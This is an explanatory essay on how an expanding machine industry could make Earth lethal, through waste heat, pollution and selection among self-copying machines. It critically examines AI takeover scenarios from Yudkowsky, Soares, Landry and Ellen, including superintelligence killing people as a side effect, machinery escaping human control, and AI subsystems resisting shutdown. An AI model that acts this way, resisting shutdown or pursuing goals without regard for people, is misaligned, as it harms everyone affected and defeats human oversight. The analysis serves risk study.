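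The 6 K level comes from simulations by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw (2018), in which heat killed some species directly and others died out after losing their food or hosts. Real food webs may be more flexible than the simulated ones. The 12 K level comes from Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber's work on the wet-bulb limit. At 42 K, water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Losing the oceans this way would take many millions of years.

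Two corrections roughly cancel in the doubling case. With feedbacks, warming would reach 6 K at about 200 times today's energy use, more than a year earlier than without them. But the upper ocean takes time to warm, which would delay each level of warming by a year or two.

Energy use would take more than 200 years to rise from the lowest level in the table to the highest at 1% annual growth, but only three years if it doubled every year. After eight years of doubling, the formula gives eventual warming of only about 3 K, which might not look like an emergency to anyone used to slower climate change, but after twelve years it gives about 40 K. On Binder's estimates for electricity generation, the first few doublings would probably take longer than a year each, but the danger comes from the last few.

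Balbi and Lingam also give a ceiling for a planet's power use on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. At one point they put it at 0.85 to 0.9, or about 300 to 1,000 TW. This looks like a slip, since their own formula gives only 0.6 K of warming at 1,000 TW. Later they put it near 1, or 10,000 TW, which fits the rest of the paper much better because it would warm the Earth by almost 6 K.

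### Solar power darkens the ground

Sunlight that falls on bare ground mostly turns into heat. If a solar panel catches it instead, and a factory uses the electricity, the heat appears at the factory. The total changes only if the panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected. For this reason Balbi and Lingam treat solar power separately. The extra heating is

Q_s = P × (A − A_s) ÷ (1 − A_s),

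where P is the sunlight that the panels absorb, A is the planet's albedo and A_s is the albedo of the panels. A perfectly black panel has an albedo of zero, so the extra heating is 30% of P.

If solar panels turned all the light they absorbed into electricity, solar power would add about a third as much heat as fusion. Ordinary panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, so they have to darken more ground for the same output. A panel that reflects 5% of the light, standing on pale desert that reflected 35%, adds about 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with 3 units for a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity. The same panel would add very little heat over dark forest or open sea.

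Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that was already flowing. That is nearly true of wind. For solar, it depends on what the panels cover. Deserts are the obvious place to put them, but panels there can add heat by absorbing sunlight that the pale ground would have reflected.

Solar panels on the ground would run short of space before they overheated the planet. Sunlight at the surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, so ordinary panels covering all land would generate roughly 5,500 TW. That is close to the energy use of an industry 250 times today's size, if a unit of electricity replaces a unit of fuel energy. By then the panels would have covered all farmland, so people would starve before the heat mattered, as on Bostrom's tiled planet.

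Covering the oceans as well would bring the total to about 19,000 TW, still far short of the 50,000 TW used by the largest industry. To reach that level, machines would need fusion, fission reactors that make their own fuel, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Balbi and Lingam note that extra sunlight from space would heat the planet much as nuclear power does. So the worst row of the heat table describes an industry that runs mainly on fusion or a similar source.

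### Yudkowsky on people being "cooked"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom*, a September 2025 episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, covered his view that superintelligence would kill everyone, either intentionally or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* reports that he pointed to the limit on how much heat the Earth can radiate. If AI-driven fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

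A summary of his interview on another podcast, Modern Wisdom, describes a similar scenario. A superintelligence builds factories that copy themselves, their number grows exponentially, and the resulting heat accidentally kills people.

His physics is sound for a fusion-powered industry hundreds of times today's size. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply 50,000 TW for about 10 million years, so heat would become a problem long before the fuel ran out. At 10 times today's energy use, though, the heat would warm the planet by only a few tenths of a degree.

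Most people would probably starve before the air got hot enough to kill them. Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree of warming cuts world wheat yields by about 6% and maize yields by about 7%, if farmers don't adapt and plants get no benefit from extra carbon dioxide. The last condition fits waste heat from fusion, which adds no carbon dioxide. At 8 K of warming, the table's estimate for 250 times today's industry, yields would drop by about half if they kept falling at the same rate, and heat during flowering would probably make the losses worse.

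The less certain part of Yudkowsky's argument is that a superintelligence would keep building on Earth until heat stopped it. It could build in space instead, or care about its own cooling.

### Boiling the oceans

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes say that advanced AI would "boil the oceans". The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, at an average of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram to 100 °C takes about 0.4 megajoules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.26. The total is

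1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ J.

An industry 2,500 times today's size, using 50,000 TW, would take more than 2,300 years to release this much heat. This estimate assumes that the water keeps all of industry's heat and none of the sun's. If the planet entered a runaway greenhouse state, it would radiate some of the heat and keep some extra sunlight, so the process would take between 2,000 and 4,000 years. Waste heat from an industry 250 times today's size would never cause a runaway greenhouse effect, because a warmer Earth could radiate the extra 10 watts per square metre.

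Killing people takes far less energy than boiling away the sea. Warming the top 100 metres of the sea by 12 K needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ joules, or a little over a year's output at 50,000 TW. People would have been dead for two millennia before the last of the sea boiled away. The phrase accurately describes what fusion could eventually do, but it overstates the energy needed to kill people by a factor of about 2,000.

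### Whether machines would want a cool planet

Machines have to get rid of heat too, so perhaps they would stop before the planet became dangerous. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 15 °C this is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Refrigerating the computer doesn't get round the limit, because pumping the heat out into warmer surroundings costs at least as much energy as the cold computer saves. A perfect computer would therefore use less energy on a cooler planet.

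Keeping the planet cooler would save computers little energy. If the planet warmed by 26 K, Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, would rise by 9%. Real chips use thousands of times that minimum, as Zhu and Zhu also point out in rougher terms, so other losses matter much more for now.

Even with perfectly efficient computers, an operator would have an incentive to keep using more power, despite heating the planet, as long as the chips worked. Expanding industry from 250 to 2,500 times its present size would supply ten times the power. By the formula, it would also raise the planet's temperature from 291 K to 314 K, so erasing each bit would take 8% more energy. The operator could still do about nine times as much computing.

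Ordinary cooling costs are a better reason to stop, but they also rise only late in the warming. In 2010 IBM installed a research computer called Aquasar in Zurich that used water at about 60 °C to cool its chips. Such a machine can shed heat into very hot air without refrigeration. If the operator instead wanted water at 50 °C when the outside air was at 70 °C, a perfect refrigerator would need electricity equal to about 6% of the heat it moved, and a good real one perhaps 12%.

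The table compares the effects of different amounts of average warming. The entries for farming and people assume that people live and farm in the same places and by the same methods as today. The entries for computers are estimates based on the cooling figures above.

| Average warming | Farming | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Wheat and maize yields down by about a fifth | More deadly heatwaves | Slightly more cooling |
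| 8 K | Staple crops fail often in hot countries | Some humid regions become deadly outdoors | Outside air or warm water still cools them |
| 12 K | Little of today's farmland is reliable | Most people live where outdoor heat can kill | Older data centres need refitting |
| 26 K | Perhaps possible near the poles | Survival perhaps possible near the poles | Refrigeration takes roughly a tenth more power in hot places |

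As waste heat warms the planet, farming fails first, then people's bodies, and computers become expensive to cool only after that. Outdoor robots would have problems before computers did, because their batteries age quickly above 60 °C and 26 K of warming would push summer afternoons in today's deserts past 70 °C. But operators could run them at night or move the industry towards the poles. Machines acting in their own interest would probably stop heating the planet before the oceans evaporated, but well after they had ruined the harvest.

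### Lovelock's case for keeping the biosphere

James Lovelock, the British chemist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, was more hopeful. In *Novacene* (2019), he expects electronic beings to replace people as the planet's most intelligent inhabitants. He argues that they would need a cool Earth as much as people do, and so would preserve the biosphere to keep it cool.

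Living things cool the planet. Plant roots and soil microbes speed up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and some sea algae give off a sulphur gas that helps clouds form. Lovelock's main worry was the sun, which gets brighter over hundreds of millions of years. Weathering takes hundreds of thousands of years to adjust carbon dioxide, which is fast enough to keep pace with a brightening sun but too slow for an industry that doubles every year.

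The biosphere also can't supply enough cooling by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each halving of carbon dioxide reduces heating by about 3.9 watts per square metre. To offset the 10 watts per square metre of waste heat from an industry 250 times today's size, carbon dioxide would have to drop from about 425 parts per million to around 70. Most crops couldn't grow in such air, so the process would starve the plants it depends on.

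Machines would have simpler options. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space, but note that dimming the sun would also leave less light for solar power. A shade that blocked about 4% of sunlight would cancel the heat of an industry 250 times today's size, and would need an area of at least 5 million square kilometres. For an industry 2,500 times today's size, it would have to block about 42%.

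Lovelock's argument is strongest for electronic beings that use little energy and plan to stay on Earth for a very long time. For a fast-growing industry, a shade cools the planet better and doesn't depend on life. The smaller shade might still save people, because crops tolerate 4% less light much better than 8 K of warming. Life would then survive because machines avoided the heat, as Lovelock hoped, but they wouldn't be relying on it.

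### Freitas's limit on self-copying machines

"Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators" (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, examines how heat would limit the speed at which microscopic robots could consume the biosphere by turning living matter into copies of themselves. Breaking down and rebuilding matter releases heat, so robots that copy themselves faster also run hotter. Freitas calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. The heat from a faster swarm would make it detectable sooner.

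The same reasoning applies to ordinary factories. If machines with a total mass M double in a time τ, and making each kilogram takes an energy e, the construction alone releases heat at a rate of

P = M × e × ln 2 ÷ τ.

Suppose building machines takes 50 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what it takes to make a car. If the industry doubled every year, construction would release 5,000 TW once the machines weighed about 4.5 trillion tonnes. If it doubled every week, the fastest case that Forethought's researchers discuss, construction would release that much heat at only 87 billion tonnes, less than a tenth of the mass of everything people have built. Faster growth therefore makes the planet dangerously hot while the industry is still fairly small, even if every machine is efficient once it is running.

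Freitas concluded that people watching for unusual heat would have time to find the swarm and destroy it, which assumes that they are able to destroy it. If people had already lost control of an industry, they could learn from its heat what was happening, but this would not give them any way to stop it.

### Moving the heat into space

If industry produces more heat than the Earth can radiate, new power plants and computers could be put in orbit. Zhu and Zhu recommend this for data centres but warn that space is a poor coolant. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so all the heat has to leave as radiation. A flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating one gigawatt therefore requires at least 0.7 square kilometres of panel, and more if sunlight falls on it.

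Launches also heat the Earth, so Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbiting data centre has to run long enough to save more heat than its rocket released. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, and each kilogram of the data centre supports 50 watts of computing, this takes only about four months.

If machines can build in space so readily, overheating the Earth would gain them only a head start of perhaps days or perhaps a few years. A system that cared even slightly about living things would lose little by waiting, but one that didn't care would have no reason to wait, or to switch off the fusion plants on Earth after moving its growth elsewhere.

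## The argument that machines would be selected to make Earth lethal

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that self-maintaining machinery will be selected to make Earth suit machines and not life, whatever goals it starts with. Their thesis is called substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material that a thing consists of. On their view, a system that cared a little about people could fit scrubbers, keep pumping out old mines and shade the planet, but the care would not last. Ellen has explained the thesis in several online posts and credits the technical reasoning to Landry. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Will Petillo (2024) draws the strong conclusion that nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, even in principle, and that the only safe course is therefore not to build one.

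### The premises

Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, has nine steps. The core of the argument fits into five:

1. Self-sufficient machinery has to make its own parts.
2. Parts and software vary, and variants whose side effects lead to more such parts will spread.
3. No control system can detect and correct all these side effects.
4. Machines and organisms need almost entirely different surroundings.
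5. The planet therefore drifts out of the range that life can survive.

Ellen defines general AI as machinery that learns and can run, maintain and produce its own components without people. A fully automated economy would count, so the definition describes something close to machine industry. Under this definition, the machinery has to replace its own parts as they wear out, which takes mines, chemical plants and chip factories.

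The variation in the second premise can come from random damage, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Petillo also includes software learned from new data, changes in how machines are assembled, and old parts connected in new ways. Suppose two repair depots start with the same software, and one learns a schedule that saves time by letting its waste pond overflow into a river. That depot repairs more robots, so other depots copy its schedule, and the overflow spreads even though polluting the river was not any system's goal.

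To stop this, a control system has to sense what is happening, model it, simulate what comes next, compare the result with its values and act. Ellen argues that each step loses information and the losses compound. Petillo thinks the effects of a world-spanning machine system would behave more like three bodies orbiting one another than like a gas. The paths of the three bodies are hard to predict because tiny errors grow, while the pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random motions of its atoms average out.

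In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo condenses the problem into a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here y is the AI's effect on the world, where positive values are good, and x is its capability. The exponent a describes how fast the AI's power of control grows with capability, and b describes how fast the number of things it must control grows. If a is 1 and b is 2, an AI with x = 0.5 does some good (+0.25), while one with x = 3 does a lot of harm (−6). Petillo also assumes that an AI with x below 1 would be too weak to prevent other disasters, such as someone else building a more dangerous AI.

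Under the formula, the argument works only if b is greater than a. Nobody has measured either exponent, and if their values were swapped, the stronger AI would do good. Petillo acknowledges that it's unclear how to prove the inequality.

### Selection without a plan

Ellen's version of the argument doesn't require any part of the system to want a changed planet. It differs from the usual argument about dangerous AI, in which a planner gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. When a reader describes the needs of machines as a "motive", Ellen objects that small dinosaurs had no motive to fly when their hair-like filaments became feathers.

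This is why the thesis covers AI that begins aligned, meaning its goals match human interests. (Petillo assumes initial alignment because a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone even without evolution.) Rules that protect people slow the machinery's growth, so parts that escape the rules leave more copies. Ellen argues that checking for errors may make this worse, because it removes only the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to multiply.

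Ellen compares such variants to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which then eat the rats and spread the parasite. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but doesn't get rid of it. The comparison fails, as Ellen points out, because a variant that speeds up the machinery's growth helps its host, and in evolutionary terms the people who hold the machinery back would be the parasites.

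### Whether machines need a lethal planet

Ellen says that machines need extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals, and an environment with little oxygen or water. For example, making silicon crystals requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, while computing works best in extreme cold.

Most of these conditions occur inside equipment. A furnace, for example, holds molten silicon a few metres from people working at room temperature. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally but says that innumerable other conditions would escape control. This claim is hard to test without examples. Machines do tolerate many conditions that kill people, such as poisoned rivers, but that doesn't mean they need them.

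Selection would also work against a variant that dried the whole planet's air to prevent rust. However much the drier air helped, the variant would lose ground, like the firm that paid to dry the atmosphere, because its rivals would get the same benefit without the effort. Selection can favour a change to the surroundings when most of the benefit goes to whoever made it, as with a beaver's dam.

Selection would favour machines that save money by polluting. A machine that runs a plant without a scrubber keeps all the money it saves, while the harm from the acid is spread across everyone. This supports only a weaker version of the second premise, in which machines would be selected to ignore the damage they do but not to make the planet suit them. Critch gives a similar account of firms that fall behind if they spend resources on people's behalf.

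### Landry's estimate of under 500 years

Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives four reasons why it would work so much faster than biological evolution:

- Machines would start with working software and factories, whereas the first cells started from almost nothing.
- Standard hardware lets machines copy useful code exactly and send it anywhere without moving much matter.
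- Machines could reproduce in days to months, while people take decades.
- Earth today is much further from the conditions that machines need than from those that organisms need, so machines would change it more.

The last reason is about how much damage machines would do, and more damage would, if anything, take longer. The others are sensible reasons to expect the damage to happen quickly, but Ellen gives no calculation that leads to 500 years.

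A rough check is possible. If a variant starts as a fraction f of all machines and grows faster than the rest by s a year, it makes up half of them after about

t = ln(1/f) ÷ s.

A variant that begins as one machine in a million must grow 2.8 percentage points a year faster than its rivals to make up half of all machines in 500 years. In an industry that doubles every year, skipping a scrubber might give a power station an advantage of about one point. At that rate, the variant would need more than 1,300 years to reach half, while the industry would grow 2,500-fold in under 12. In a fast expansion, the machines' initial designs therefore matter far more than selection among them. Selection matters more in a mature industry that lasts for centuries, or when machines learn a harmful behavior and share it as a software update, which could take hours.

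Landry's estimate could also turn out right for reasons that have little to do with selection, such as ordinary industrial growth. An industry growing by only 1.6% a year would be about 2,800 times its present size after five centuries, and its pollution and heat would increase accordingly.

### Exact copying

Several readers replied that engineers can prevent machines from evolving. Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the equation

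R = h² × S,

where S is how far the selected parents differ from the average, R is how far their offspring do, and h² is the share of the difference that offspring inherit. If h² is zero, nothing evolves, however strong the selection.

Machines can keep inherited errors very close to zero. A robot's bent arm isn't passed on to new robots, because the factory builds them from a blueprint. When software is copied, a common 256-bit checksum would miss only about one in 10⁷⁷ random errors, whereas a human child is born with around 60 new mutations. A commenter called Dakara proposed going further, with a hundred or even ten thousand layers of defence that monitor one another and replace any layer that fails.

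Ellen agrees that such methods work for flipped bits and for aircraft software that hardly changes, but doubts that they extend to vaguer errors, such as a factory's unexpected effect on a wetland, or to a system that keeps learning. Landry gives the example of a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out the panel's bolts, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls.

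The example shows a weakness in counting layers. If a hundred layers each fail a tenth of the time, independently of one another, they all fail together once in 10¹⁰⁰ times. But if one mistake in a million gets past every layer because no designer thought to check for it, the failure rate is one in a million, and adding more layers doesn't lower it.

Exact copying prevents accidental changes, but not those a system acquires by learning. Petillo argues that a learning system is changing, that a changing system is evolving, and that nobody can predict or control an evolving system. The last two steps need more support. Learned changes lead to evolution only if machines pass them on and the changes affect how many copies get made, and a system can be unpredictable in detail yet stay within limits. An operator could also test each new skill before releasing it. Testing would slow the machinery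 down, so this reply is strongest where no faster rival exists.

### Leaving Earth

Some readers pointed out that machines could work elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answers that a population has no common will, so expecting machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. The machines that stayed to use Earth's resources would multiply there. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* adds that a barrier between machines and life would have to stay perfect forever, because a single gap would let through machines that consume everything.

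Ellen is right that leaving wouldn't happen by itself. The pinhole argument is weaker, because an intruder still needs time to grow. If 1,000 tonnes of stray machinery landed and doubled every year, it would take 30 years to match the mass of everything people have built, and guards would have most of that time to find it. If it doubled every week, they would have about seven months. The barrier needs to be quick to repair rather than perfect. But the guards would also be machines, and over a long enough time they could drift too.

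### Stopping in time

If people can foresee the drift, an aligned superintelligence presumably can too. One commenter compared it to a villager who loves his neighbours, learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a monster, and acts before the full moon. Dakara suggested that an AI could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself, stop modifying itself, or move to organic hardware.

Landry objects that the AI would have to stay aligned until it reached the right conclusion, have no other goal it valued more, and contain no subsystem that resisted the shutdown. Petillo thinks timing matters. An AI still in a laboratory might only need to persuade its operators not to build it. Once its machines had spread across the world, a shutdown order would favour whichever parts were hardest to shut down. An AI that limited itself might also be outcompeted by one that didn't.

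Landry's list shows only that a safe ending isn't guaranteed, while the thesis claims that one is impossible. Ellen answers the point about organic hardware by saying that a system that moved to it completely would no longer be artificial, so the argument wouldn't apply. That answer concedes the point, since people would care whether they survived, not what the system was called. Petillo's worry about less careful rivals is more serious, but it concerns competition and would remain even if evolution played no part.

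### Plausible or inevitable

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* claims only that the argument is plausible and leaves out the proof that control must fall short. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that an unfamiliar proof can look like squiggles on a whiteboard, and that readers needed to understand the overall shape of the argument first. Readers may need that overview, but a proof they can't examine gives them no reason to accept the conclusion.

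Landry offers one piece of mathematics in the comments, which appears to be Rice's theorem. It establishes that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. Landry infers that nobody can check whether an AI is aligned. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and engineers can choose to build programs that they can check. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. Landry would answer that a learning AI can't be restricted in this way. A proof about code also doesn't cover what a factory does to a river. The theorem doesn't settle either of these practical difficulties.

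Another commenter suspected that the argument relies on infinite time, in which every possible accident eventually happens. Petillo denies this, and Ellen puts the relevant period at decades to centuries. The difference is large. If control has a constant chance p of failing each year, the chance that it has failed after t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

This approaches certainty for any p above zero. If p is 1%, failure within 500 years is more than 99% likely. If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.05%, and it takes nearly 700,000 years to reach 50%. To support "within 500 years" rather than only "eventually", Landry and Ellen would have to show that p is large or rises quickly, and they haven't.

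Ellen also argues that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to build the machinery, since a mistake could kill everyone. Ellen notes that even practical difficulty would justify restricting AI. The risk of such a mistake is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a plausible danger is inevitable.

### The Great Oxidation

The closest natural precedent began about 2.4 billion years ago, when a byproduct of life changed the air. Cyanobacteria, a group of microbes, had evolved a kind of photosynthesis that uses water:

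CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

CH₂O stands for sugars, and the oxygen was waste. Earlier photosynthetic microbes had used hydrogen, hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron instead of water. Those substances were plentiful only in some places, so cyanobacteria, which used water, could live in far more of the sunlit sea.

Iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes reacted with the new oxygen, possibly for hundreds of millions of years, before much could build up in the air. Geologists date the rise from a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen and disappears from rocks of about this age. Genming Luo and colleagues estimated in 2016 that oxygen took between one and ten million years to rise past that level. Simon Poulton and colleagues reported in 2021 that it then came and went, and stayed permanently only from about 2.2 billion years ago. It probably didn't approach today's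 level until about 400 million years ago.

Oxygen is poisonous to many anaerobes, organisms that live without it, because it forms reactive molecules that wreck their enzymes. Anaerobes must have lost most of the sunlit surface. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, since microbes leave few fossils that would show it, though popular accounts often describe a mass extinction. Oxygen may also have helped cause severe ice ages by destroying methane that was keeping the planet warm, although the dates are uncertain. In 2019 Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues found signs that the total output of living things collapsed about 2.05 billion years ago. They attributed this to a shortage of nutrients at the end of the episode, not to poisoning.

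Anaerobes are still common. They live in sea-floor mud, waterlogged soil, the deep water of the Black Sea and rock far underground. In the human colon they outnumber other bacteria by at least a hundred to one.

The Great Oxidation is good evidence that self-replicating things can transform a planet's air without intending to, but poor evidence that selection makes a planet suit them. Cyanobacteria spread because using water in photosynthesis gave each cell an advantage, while the oxygen they released reached relatives and competitors alike. It even harmed the cells that made it, because oxygen destroys the enzyme that many of them use to take nitrogen from the air. Some cyanobacteria now protect that enzyme in thick-walled cells, an adaptation to the air their own waste produced. Machine industry might similarly end up sealing its computers against its own fumes.

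Unlike cyanobacteria, machines could measure the air and change course if whatever directed them had a reason to. The change would also be much faster. Even one million years is 2,000 times as long as Landry's 500, and the slower change gave microbes time to evolve defences and eventually to use oxygen for energy. Trees and people reproduce over decades, so they would have only a few dozen generations in 500 years. Microbes could probably find refuge from machine industry in the same mud and rock that sheltered the anaerobes, but people and their crops could not.

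## How much damage an indifferent expansion would do

If selection is too slow to shape a fast expansion, the damage depends mainly on how large the industry grows, what powers it and how much it pollutes per tonne of output. The table compares the main kinds of damage at the three sizes. It assumes that emissions per unit of output stay at today's level and that people keep living and farming where they do now.

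| Cause | Size | Change | Does farming fail over large regions? | Can people live unprotected? | Does the industry suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | 10 times | 0.3 K of warming | No | Yes | No |
| Waste heat | 250 times | 8 K of warming | Yes, mostly in hot countries | Not in some humid regions | Cooling costs slightly more |
| Waste heat | 2,500 times | Runaway warming | Yes, in the end everywhere | No | Yes, but later than people do |
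| Burning all the fossil fuel | Any | 5 K of warming or more | Yes | Mostly, with more deadly heatwaves | Hardly |
| Sulphur | 10 times | Rain at pH 4.3 | No, if farmers spread lime | Yes, with more lung disease | Steel rusts a little faster |
| Sulphur | 250 times | Rain at pH 3 and thick haze, for about two years | Yes | Many would die early | Faster rust, more filters |
| Sulphur | 2,500 times | Rain at pH 2 and smog, for about ten weeks | Yes, for at least a season | Many would die within weeks | Fast rust, dim solar panels |
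| Mining waste | 10 times | 10,000 km² buried a year | Only near mines and smelters | Yes, away from them | No |
| Mining waste | 250 times | 250,000 km² buried a year | Yes, if tailings reach the rivers | Yes, with clean water | Copper ore runs out within a year |
| Mining waste | 2,500 times | 2.5 million km² buried a year | Yes | Yes, with clean water | Copper ore runs out in about a month |
| Loss of oxygen | Any | A few per cent at most | No | Yes | No |
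| Drying of the air | Any | None, unless machines dry it on purpose | No | Yes | No |

Each row covers one cause alone, but the causes would interact. Sulphur haze reflects sunlight, so it would offset some of the warming from carbon dioxide until the fuel ran out. Rain would then clear the haze within days, and the warming it had offset would follow. Crops also grow shallower roots in acid soil, so they would be less likely to survive the droughts that come with heat.

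### Why harvests would fail first

In most of the table's rows where people die, food runs out before the air becomes unbreathable or the temperature becomes intolerable. The world's grain stocks usually cover about four months of use, so one failed growing season worldwide would cause famine.

How industry would first harm crops depends on its energy source. An industry 250 times today's size that burned coal would damage crops with acid rain in its first growing season, while warming from its carbon dioxide would take years. If it ran on fusion and its smelters captured their sulphur, waste heat would probably be the first byproduct to ruin harvests worldwide, at around 200 times today's energy use. If it ran on ground-based solar panels, they would cover the farmland before the heat did much harm.

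For most pollutants, the total released is proportional to

S × e,

where S is the size of the industry and e is its emissions per unit of output, both as multiples of today's. Cutting e by 95% would make an industry 250 times today's size only as dirty as one 12.5 times today's size at present rates. Its sulphur would then no longer ruin crops across the world. But if growth continued, the cut would buy only log₂ 20, or 4.3, doublings, which is a little over four years for an industry that doubles every year. To hold sulphur at today's total, an industry 2,500 times as large would have to cut its emissions per unit by 99.96%. No ordinary scrubber does that, so it would have to stop burning fuel and change how it smelts.

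For waste heat, e is the energy used per unit of output, and there is less room to cut it. Steelworks already use only two or three times the minimum energy that physics allows for making steel from ore, so even perfect steelworks could double output at most about one and a half times without releasing more heat. Chips are much further from their limit. The damage from an expansion therefore depends heavily on emissions per unit of output for acid and metals, but much less for heat.

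### Regional damage, mass extinction, human extinction and sterilisation

Arguments about AI and the biosphere often run together outcomes that need very different amounts of damage.

Regional damage means that farms, forests or fisheries fail across areas as big as countries while most people carry on elsewhere. Smelting has already caused this kind of damage around Norilsk. An equally careless industry ten times today's size would cause it in hundreds of places.

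A mass extinction that humans survive would require a change that reaches every continent. In Strona and Bradshaw's simulations, 6 K of warming wiped out most species. Burning all the fossil fuel could warm the planet by nearly that much, and waste heat from an industry 250 times today's size would warm it by more. If the heat halved wheat and maize yields, the human population wouldn't necessarily halve, because livestock eat about a third of the world's grain and people could eat that grain instead. But people would have to share the remaining grain, and billions might still die.

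Humans would go extinct only if the survivors also ran out of refuges. At 8 K of warming, people could still farm in much of Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia if the soil and rain were clean enough. Machines would also shed heat most easily there, so data centres might displace the survivors. If they didn't, byproducts would probably kill everyone only if industry grew to more than a thousand times its present size, or if a smaller industry kept adding long-lasting poisons for centuries.

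Sterilising the surface is far harder. Some microbes grow at up to 122 °C, and an industry 2,500 times today's size would need roughly 400 to 750 years to heat the whole sea to that temperature. Microbes deep in the rock would survive longer, since heat takes thousands of years to travel through a kilometre of rock.

### How much of the biosphere people could lose

Whether people survived a mass extinction would depend partly on how many species they need. In *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity, argues that they need very few. It estimates that each basic ecosystem service, such as fixing nitrogen, takes between one and 20 species. It multiplies its counts by the world's 85 to 500 biomes, or types of habitat, and gets roughly 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of all species. Losing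 the rest would take about 7,000 years at present extinction rates.

The estimate is very rough, as the group admits. It leaves out some services and many species that the useful ones depend on, and it counts some species twice. The essay compares it with the estimate from MELiSSA, a European project on closed life support for space, which puts the minimum at about 25 larger species.

The group also doubts that the collapse of one ecosystem causes others to collapse. Volcanic eruptions, the herbicide Agent Orange and mountaintop mining have all destroyed whole landscapes without destroying neighbouring ones, and the ruined land tended to recover in 40 to 80 years. The Netherlands has only about 15% of its original biodiversity left by one measure, and it is still among Europe's wealthiest countries.

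The main opposing view comes from work on planetary boundaries, proposed safe limits for the Earth as a whole, which finds that species are already dying out too fast. EcoResilience Initiative replies that the boundary marks where scientists stop being sure of the effects, and that the danger should depend on how many species remain. One reader of the essay questioned its confidence about running out of minerals, arguing that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock might take more than the whole world economy. The reader agreed that this wouldn't threaten human survival.

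The argument is fairly convincing for a world that people run. But it assumes they will look after the few species they need and replace failing natural services with fertiliser, lime, irrigation and desalinated water, all of which come from industry. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser feeds roughly half of humanity, so if machine industry stopped making it for farmers, billions of people would go hungry before any pollution reached them. The essay also predicts that climate change will stop at 3 or 4 degrees, partly because people would cool the planet artificially if it got worse. People who had lost control of industry would not have the rockets or aircraft to do this.

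The examples of recovery don't apply well here either. Plants and animals return to a burnt hillside from the living land around it, but warming or acid rain over the whole planet would leave few healthy places for them to come from. The Netherlands relies on other countries' soil to grow much of its animal feed. If extinctions sped up in proportion to industry, the 7,000 years would shrink to 28 at 250 times today's size and to about three at 2,500 times. That is probably too pessimistic, because farming causes most habitat loss today and machines don't need food.

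Species counts are also a poor measure of famine. Wheat, rice and maize supply nearly half of the calories people eat. An industry could leave almost every species alive and still starve billions of people by overheating those three crops while they flower.

### Soares on death as a side effect

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI's indifference alone would kill everyone. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he says that an AI with strange goals could get more of what it wanted by collecting more sunlight and running more computers. As its infrastructure spread, humans would die "as a side effect", like ants where a skyscraper is built.

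In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls this outcome overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each be enough to produce it. Living things hold energy that a machine could burn. If machines surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, so a cautious AI would have a reason to get rid of them. Soares argues that the sun's far greater supply of energy wouldn't protect the forests, because an indifferent AI can use both.

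Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. That is about right for land. Burning the world's 1.1 trillion tonnes of living matter would release some 2 × 10²² joules, or nearly nine days of sunlight on the same ground. This would run an industry 250 times today's size for only about seven weeks. Burning the forests would still be worthwhile for a system that placed no value on them and could harvest them with little effort.

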